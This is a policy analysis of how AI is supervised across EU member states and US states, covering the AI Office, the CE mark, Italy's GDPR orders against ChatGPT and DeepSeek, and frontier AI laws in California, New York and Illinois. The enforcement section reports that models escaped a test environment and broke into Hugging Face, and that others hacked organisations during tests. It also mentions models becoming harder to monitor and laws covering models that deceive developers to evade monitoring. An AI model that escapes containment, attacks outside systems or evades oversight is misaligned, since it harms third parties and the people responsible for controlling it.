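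| A system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Which authority supervises an AI product depends partly on who made it. A start-up in Lyon that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model answers to a French authority, while the model's developer could sell a nearly identical tool under the AI Office's supervision.

For systems in its remit, the AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority and some others. It can inspect business premises in the EU, seal them and question staff. If a company offers commitments, the office can make them binding and close the case. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover per day. Fines for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

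National authorities lose the corresponding powers over these systems. An authority that suspects an infringement can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must either announce within four months that it will act or explain within that time why it won't. Host regulators were in a similar position under the 1985 fund directive, except that the home authority had no deadline for a reply.

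The amendment does give a home state a small role. The AI Office sends incident reports, and copies of its information requests, to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. It must also inform that authority before an inspection. The authority can help with the inspection, but being in that country gives it no say over whether the product may be sold elsewhere.

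### High-risk systems and the CE mark

The Act comes closer to a passport in its rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, and safety components in transport or surgical robots. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale. The provider then signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. According to the Act's preamble, the mark lets the system move freely within the single market, and member states should not unjustifiably obstruct it.

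No public authority has to approve most of these systems. For uses such as recruitment and credit, the provider assesses the system itself. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance, may have to go through a notified body, an outside testing organisation, often private, that a member state has designated. Notified bodies also examine products such as many medical devices under the laws that already cover them. The Act also allows the EU to accept foreign test bodies by international agreement.

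A provider can choose a notified body in another member state, and the resulting certificate is valid throughout the EU. Notified bodies earn fees from the companies they assess, and a strict one may lose customers, so the incentive that worried regulators about Malta could return.

The EU has centralised checks before sale in one case. If a high-risk system falls under the AI Office and needs an outside assessment, the amendment makes the office responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the testing to a notified body acting on its behalf, and can withdraw the task if the body does it badly. The developer pays for the tests. Because most product-related systems are outside the AI Office's remit, this will mainly apply to biometric systems that a developer builds on its own model. It is still an early form of central approval for at least some AI products.

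The CE mark leaves host states more power than the UCITS passport does. The check that allows a high-risk AI system to move freely within the single market is often weaker than a home authorisation, but any national market surveillance authority can re-examine a system sold in its country, wherever the provider is based.

This part of the Act does not yet operate. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products covered by EU safety law. Even then, a type of system already on the market will generally need no assessment until its design changes significantly. AI systems change often, so how many of these systems need assessment will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

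### What room remains for national rules

The AI Act has no ban on extra host-state rules as direct as the one in the 1985 fund directive. The closest equivalent is the first paragraph of the preamble, which describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A preamble guides courts in reading a law but does not itself create obligations. The binding effect comes from the Act's detailed common rules, which a state may not contradict or duplicate.

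The boundary of the field covered by the common rules remains hard to draw. A national licence for chatbots would clearly fall inside it, but a general law on defamation, professional secrecy or the protection of children falls outside, even though it may force a developer to change its product for one country. Countries can also act through data protection law, as Italy has against two chatbots.

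The Act also directly authorises some national restrictions. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and it allows collective agreements to do the same. If a state forbade employers to use software to rank staff for dismissal, a provider could still sell a CE-marked ranking tool there, but its customers could not use it for that purpose. States may also restrict the use of remote biometric identification more tightly than the Act does. Neither kind of rule requires the provider to get its product approved again, but both can shrink a market as much as a ban on sales.

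Then there are the safeguard procedures, which the 2026 amendment left alone. They work roughly as follows when, say, the Spanish authority thinks that a hiring tool from a Dutch company is dangerous:

1. The Spanish authority evaluates the tool. If it does not comply with the Act, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most.
2. If the company fails to act, Spain may provisionally ban or restrict the tool on its own market. It must inform the Commission and the other member states at once.
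3. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other states must take appropriate measures of their own.
4. If another authority objects, or if the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission decides whether Spain was right. It has six months from the notification.

Under Article 82, an authority can demand measures against a high-risk system that fully complies with the Act if the system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. UCITS host states never had a power this broad. The main limit on the Article 82 power is that the Commission reviews each decision afterwards and can overturn one state's ban or extend it across the EU.

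But these national powers do not seem to apply to the best-known products. The AI Office alone enforces the Act for a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, so Spain could only send a request and wait up to four months for an answer. Under the AI Act, a host state has less emergency power over the most widely used AI systems than it has over a crypto exchange under other rules. A government that wants to act faster therefore has a strong reason to look for a different law.

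Italy's Law 132 of 2025 shows how a national AI law can coexist with the common rules. It provides that it creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. It also requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, requires professionals to tell clients when they use it, and makes spreading harmful deepfakes a criminal offence. Most of these rules concern the people who use AI. The rule on children is harder to classify, because a company that wants to comply may need to check ages and collect consent in Italy. That rule could work as an add-on rule despite the law's disclaimer, and nobody has yet established how far the disclaimer would protect a developer in court.

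Penalties can also differ between member states. For systems outside the AI Office's remit, the Act sets maximum fines, but each state writes its own penalty rules, as each did for UCITS.

### Enforcement so far

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* took the offer as a sign of how little the EU could demand. Anthropic was also under pressure to provide its Mythos model. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a spokesman said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

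The first serious cases came just before the Commission's powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, officials said in a report on Euronext.

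The office that received these reports was small. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Three days later, the Commission announced 38 additional staff, McNeil reported. The three figures measure different things, and it is unclear how far they overlap.

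In late August the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The evaluation unit has roughly one member for each of these companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

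OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the office was asking providers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

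Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had asked both companies questions but had not opened formal proceedings against either.

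The outcome of the cases may also depend on a gap in the law. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. If they are right, the EU has no power over the stage at which the most serious known failures occurred. Anderljung and colleagues considered a development licence for that stage.

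National supervision has been slower still. The Act's governance chapter, in force since August 2025, requires each state to designate its authorities. The amendment's preamble gives delays in setting up those authorities and missing technical standards as the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. That criticism is fair for the postponed rules, but moving supervision of chatbots and platforms to the AI Office was a substantial change.

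### One supervisor instead of 27

Central supervision suits frontier models better than it suits funds. Each of the few frontier developers sells the same model in every member state, so 27 evaluations would mostly repeat one another, and experts who can test such models are scarce. A single office also stops member states from competing to be the most convenient home for developers.

The EU could centralise supervision of general-purpose models more easily than financial supervision. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency like ESMA, so the *Meroni* objection does not arise. Also, no country stood to lose an established industry of authorising models, as Luxembourg might with funds.

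However, the Commission enforces the AI Act while also negotiating trade with the United States and trying to build up a European AI industry. McNeil notes that the Commission's recent antitrust fines on American technology companies have already irked President Trump. A national securities regulator has fewer such interests to weigh when it penalises a foreign firm. If the AI Office hesitates for political reasons or lacks the staff, no other authority can enforce the Act's duties for models.

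Critics who support central supervision mostly want more of it. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use all of the Act's powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

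The amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of staff. Dividing the work among home states would not solve the shortage, because each state that wanted to host a frontier developer would need a team able to test the developer's models, and every other state would need a way to judge whether that team was good enough.

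## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A national authority that cannot use the AI Act against a chatbot may be able to use another law. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, has ordered the companies behind several chatbots to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which in practice means withdrawing the service there. It based its orders against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. A passport limited to AI rules would not have prevented either order.

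### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards may also have been visible. The Garante learned of the fault from the press. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data.

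*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) explains that the Garante's objections went well beyond the leak. The Garante found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. A chatbot cannot run without processing what its users type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

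None of these findings concerned how capable or dangerous the model was. OpenAI could have received the same order even if the model had passed every safety test that Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

OpenAI offered to cooperate within days, and its managers met the authority by video on 5 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended. They required it to:

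- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to users before they registered
- let people in Italy object to that use, whether or not they used ChatGPT
- let them have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased
- justify training on users' data by their consent or by its own "legitimate interest", and no longer by its contract with them
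- ask users their age before letting them in.

The other two conditions required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante, and to submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available again on 28 April, four weeks after the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the same case, lists the changes OpenAI had made by then. OpenAI's new form for objections and deletion requests was open to users across Europe, so an order that applied only in Italy had changed the product elsewhere too.

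Other changes were less substantial. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed, but a child could lie. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and in the meantime offered them an email address and a form.

On the day of the deadline, OpenAI placed notices for the campaign in two newspapers, one of which also ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. ChatGPT stayed online during the dispute.

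### The one-stop shop and the move to Ireland

The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU. Under the GDPR, each national authority is normally responsible for its own territory. But if a company established in the EU processes data in a way that affects people in several member states, the authority of the state where it has its main or only establishment takes the lead, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. The lead authority handles the case, consults the other authorities concerned and makes the binding decision. Its role resembles that of a fund's home authority, except that it does not approve anything in advance.

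A company based entirely outside the EU must still obey the GDPR if it offers its service to people in the EU. But it has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it separately. OpenAI says it set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. The Irish authority did not formally recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024.

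By then the Garante had opened formal proceedings, and it continued with most of the case. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to it, identified a legal basis before it began training, informed people properly, set up a system for checking ages or carried out the campaign ordered in 2023.

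OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the Garante had been entitled to open the case but had to hand it over once Ireland became the lead authority.

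The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the matters it considered ongoing. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The court also noted that other authorities had sent Ireland their files on OpenAI.

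Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, are not persuaded by this reasoning. A lead authority has its powers because the company is established in its country, so they doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before the company was established there. If they are right, no authority in Italy or elsewhere in the EU can now punish those early breaches. A company could then launch in the EU, open an office there later and escape penalties for breaches in between. In March the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

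The court listed some powers that the one-stop shop leaves to other authorities. An authority can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own state, or that substantially affects people only there. It can also act if the lead authority declines the case. Under Article 66, it can take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures apply only on its own territory and for no more than three months, but it can ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent binding decision if it thinks final measures are needed. Article 66 lets a data protection authority intervene immediately and explain itself afterwards, whereas a host authority dealing with a crypto firm has to notify the home authority and let it act first.

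### The order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, millions of people downloaded the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its release. Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer organisation, complained to the Garante, which on 28 January sent questions to the two companies that run the service. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

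The companies behind DeepSeek replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to do so and had removed the app from Italian app stores. They also said that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante blocked the service on 30 January. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), notes that people in Italy could still reach the chatbot through its website and that existing users could still log in. It lists several breaches, including a privacy policy available only in English, storage of data in China without the required safeguards and no representative in the EU. Disobeying the order is a criminal offence in Italy.

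The order covers the service those two companies run. DeepSeek also publishes its model for others to use, and the order does not stop an Italian firm from running a copy on its own computers.

Other member states did not follow with bans for the general public. Authorities in 13 European jurisdictions opened investigations, and the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on AI enforcement, IAPP reported. The Netherlands banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Belgium advised officials not to use it, according to 9to5Mac.

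In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps in Germany, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms must review such reports, but they decide whether to remove the content. Google refused to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that this route could make an app illegal in one member state and acceptable in another on the basis of non-binding notices.

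If DeepSeek opened an office in, say, Dublin and had it recognised, the other authorities would have to hand over their pending cases under the Rome court's reasoning. Christakis and Monga use this example to show how much a company could gain from a well-timed move.

### The law outside the AI rules

A UCITS authorisation binds host states only on matters that the common rules settle (the "coordinated field"). The more law falls outside that field, the less the authorisation guarantees. For funds, this outside law mainly made selling more expensive and did not affect the portfolio.

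Data protection law affects a chatbot much more deeply, because it covers the material used to train the model and every conversation with a user. Defining the coordinated field broadly might not help. Vandamme would have left nearly all national rules aimed specifically at funds to the home state, but the GDPR applies to businesses of all kinds, not specifically to AI.

Other laws can also keep an AI service out of a country, or force its developer to change it there:

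- A consumer authority could act against misleading claims about what a chatbot can do, or against unfair subscription terms.
- A court could forbid a service that reproduces protected books or songs, under that country's copyright law.
- Child safety rules could require age checks or parental consent, as Italy's 2025 AI law does for children under 14.
- Prosecutors could pursue a company whose product generates criminal material.

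Different bodies enforce these laws, and a GDPR lead authority has no say over any of them. A developer could satisfy the AI Office about its model and the Irish authority about its data, and still face a copyright injunction in Germany.

The AI Act can be extended to matters that other laws also cover. Since 2 December 2026 it has applied to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. These images also fall under child protection and criminal law, and someone who spreads them can still be prosecuted under national law.

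There is some evidence that laws other than the AI rules affect when companies release models in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 total cases mainly to regulation, and data protection law was the main regulatory barrier. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases.

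The last finding may not hold, because the Act's duties for models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The reasons for each delay are also inferred from public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulation. The comparison with the UK still shows that a common legal text does not determine how hard it is to enter a market. The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but the UK had fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to less aggressive enforcement and quicker guidance.

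The problem also seems to be shrinking. GovAI found no case in the first five months of 2026 of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. One possible reason is that authorities have clarified how the law applies. In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board issued the first Europe-wide opinion on personal data in AI training.

### Acting when nobody else did

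The best defence of the Garante is that it acted when nobody else did. ChatGPT had been on the market for four months without a lead authority in the EU, and the AI Act was not yet law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations that spring, but none had published a final decision about the launch by March 2026. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official in another member state had confidently told the paper's author that that country's decision on OpenAI was ready.

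The same article is sceptical about the fine but credits the 2023 block with producing, within weeks, a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. According to the article, wider pressure from European regulators also helped persuade OpenAI to establish itself in the EU. The notice and the opt-out were real gains, though the age check was weak, but the block also left people in Italy without the service for four weeks.

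The defence is weaker for the fine. By November 2024 Ireland was the lead authority, and its record does not suggest that it would have dropped a case sent there. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices and easier ways to object. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using such posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Ireland imposed no fine in either case, but both results applied across the EU. Christakis and Monga ask whether Ireland could have punished OpenAI for the launch.

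The DeepSeek case shows the limits of a national ban. OpenAI negotiated to get its Italian users back, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in force in March 2026. Meanwhile, *DeepSeek One Year Later* found that use of the service had grown by 960% worldwide.

If OpenAI had already had a recognised Irish establishment in March 2023, Italy could still have tried to block ChatGPT under Article 66. Orders under that article can last at most three months, which would have been long enough, since OpenAI met the conditions for ChatGPT's return in less than a month. The DeepSeek ban had lasted more than thirteen months by March 2026. The Garante would have needed the lead authority or the European Data Protection Board to keep such a ban in place against a company with an EU establishment.

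## US state frontier AI laws that can recognise federal rules

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have each adopted a law for frontier AI developers since September 2025. None of the three laws requires models to be approved, so a developer has no authorisation from one state to use in another. But each law allows the state to accept compliance with a federal rule instead of compliance with its own rules.

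### One template in three states

The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the text with one modelled on California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July.

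All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws don't cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are, and more efficient training could put more capable models below the threshold. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

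The laws are about "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

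A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects unreleased weights. It chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking the framework. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report serious safety incidents and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Nobody has to approve these documents before the model goes on sale.

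The laws differ mainly in deadlines, registration and audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
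| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, with a share of the regulator's costs |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Registration is the closest requirement to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. But the statement only lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and neither law makes registration depend on whether a model is safe.

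The Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. It gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Another state could usefully accept such a report, though the auditor checks only the developer's compliance and does not certify that any model is safe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators removed requirements for outside evaluation from drafts of the California and New York laws.

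Lawyers disagree about whether three such laws amount to one standard. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes an emerging common regulatory model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork. Both descriptions fit the laws' current requirements. A company can write one framework for all three states because the lists of required topics are almost identical, but it must file a separate copy of any incident report with each state because none accepts a filing made in another. New York's office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so the laws may diverge.

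### How a state recognises a federal rule

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the same basic procedure in all three states:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the conditions in the state's law. The federal rules on incident reporting must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's.
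2. A developer that wants to follow the federal rule declares this to the agency.
3. The state then treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duties, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

California and New York can recognise federal rules only for incident reporting. A developer that follows a designated federal rule must still publish its framework and transparency reports under state law. New York also requires the developer to send it a copy of every incident report that goes to the federal authorities, at the same time.

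The Illinois clause covers the whole act, including frameworks and audits, but its conditions are harder to meet. The federal document must also address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require equivalent independent audits. If Congress passed a law that required incident reports within 48 hours but no audits, California and New York could designate it. Illinois could not do so, even for incident reporting, because the state can designate only a document that meets every condition.

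Equivalence can also be hard to judge. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law that two members of Congress published in June 2026. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' in one respect, since it did not require that anyone be harmed. But it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. A California official could therefore reasonably judge the federal definition either stricter or weaker than the state's.

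The states set their own terms for recognising federal rules, which a UCITS host state cannot do. Each state decides which federal rules count. California and New York don't have to designate any, and both must withdraw a designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. Each state's attorney general can also seek penalties when a developer breaks the federal rule it relied on. A large developer that relied on the same rule in all three states and failed to report one incident could owe up to $3 million in state penalties, in addition to any federal penalty.

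These clauses can also help states defend their laws in court. Under implied pre-emption, American courts can find that a federal law displaces state law even where Congress has not said so, for example because a company could not obey both. Morrison Foerster argues that a state law that allows for federal standards is less likely to conflict with them, and so more likely to survive.

States do not yet have a binding federal frontier AI law to designate. The law that Illinois enacted recognises only federal documents. Under a different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* as introduced, a developer could have met some of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

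### The securities law of 1996

Congress has taken the opposite approach with securities. For most of the twentieth century, a company or fund selling securities to the public nationwide had to satisfy state regulators as well as the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Many states practised "merit review", which let officials refuse an offering they thought unfair or too risky, even if the seller had disclosed everything. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering on these grounds.

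The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 ended this for "covered securities". These include shares listed on the main exchanges, units in mutual funds registered with the SEC and some private offerings to wealthier investors. A state may not require their registration or review their merits. The states kept three powers over mutual funds and these private offerings:

- They can require a notice filing, mostly copies of papers already filed with the SEC.
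- They can charge a fee, and suspend sales if the seller does not file or pay.
- They can investigate and prosecute fraud.

For listed shares, Congress also removed the filings and fees, leaving the states only their powers against fraud. None of this depends on the states' consent, and a state that thinks the SEC's review is poor cannot withdraw recognition.

The reform largely removed state approval as a barrier for covered securities, but much of the paperwork remained. A mutual fund sold nationwide still has to file and pay fees state by state, on schedules that differ, and many fund companies hire specialist firms to keep track. European funds were in a similar position after the 2011 change to notification.

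Sellers also moved towards the kinds of offering that Congress had freed from state review. Small public offerings under an SEC exemption called Regulation A still needed state approval. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2012 that the number cleared by the SEC had fallen from 56 in 1998 to one in 2011. It named state review as one of several causes. Over the same period, private offerings under a rule that let them avoid state review came to dominate their part of the market, even among companies small enough to use other exemptions. This suggests sellers valued avoiding state review, though the rule had other attractions, such as no limit on the amount raised. In 2015 the SEC freed larger Regulation A offerings from state review too. Massachusetts and Montana sued to block the change and lost.

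The states' remaining power to pursue fraud let one state start a process that changed the securities business nationwide, without reviewing any securities in advance. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, used a 1921 state law to investigate the investment bank Merrill Lynch, whose analysts had publicly recommended shares that they disparaged in private. Merrill paid $100 million and changed how it paid its analysts. A year later, ten firms agreed with state and federal regulators to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate research from investment banking.

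A similar law for AI would bar states from reviewing a model that a federal authority had cleared, but would still let them require notices, charge fees and bring fraud cases. New York and Illinois already require notices and fees under their registration rules. All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which an attorney general could use as the basis for a case. A developer could then enter every state at once, but one state might still force it to change its product or its conduct everywhere, much as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT.

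### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has moved away from overriding state AI laws, at least in the leading bills. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on them. The Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the act could have displaced the three frontier laws, but not generally applicable laws or rules on what happens after a model is deployed.

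The draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, the July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

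*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the revised bill with two other major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft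 has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023. A federal approval would satisfy federal law in all 50 states, but states could still apply stronger rules, so it would not guarantee access to every state's market. The 1985 UCITS directive also set minimum rules, but only a fund's home member state could exceed them, whereas this kind of federal minimum would let every state set stricter rules for every developer.

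If the US copied the European solution, only a developer's home state could add stricter rules. California would then in effect write those rules for most of the industry, so the change would be smaller than it seems.

While Congress debates, the federal government relies on agreements with companies. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had arranged to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls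 are due by the end of January.

The accord may therefore bring in auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but it does not displace any state law. It is also unclear whether a state could recognise it. The January standards might count as a federal "guidance document", but a state could designate them only if they also contained equivalent rules on incident reporting.

The Trump administration has also acted against state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. One likely argument is that a state may not regulate business across the country. The Supreme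 Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including those raised in other states.

### For and against pre-emption

A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can set the terms for all of them. If Illinois requires an audit, people in Ohio pay part of the cost without having voted for it. Registering in 50 states would also achieve little more than registering once. Catastrophic risks are national, and the federal government has intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that no state office can match.

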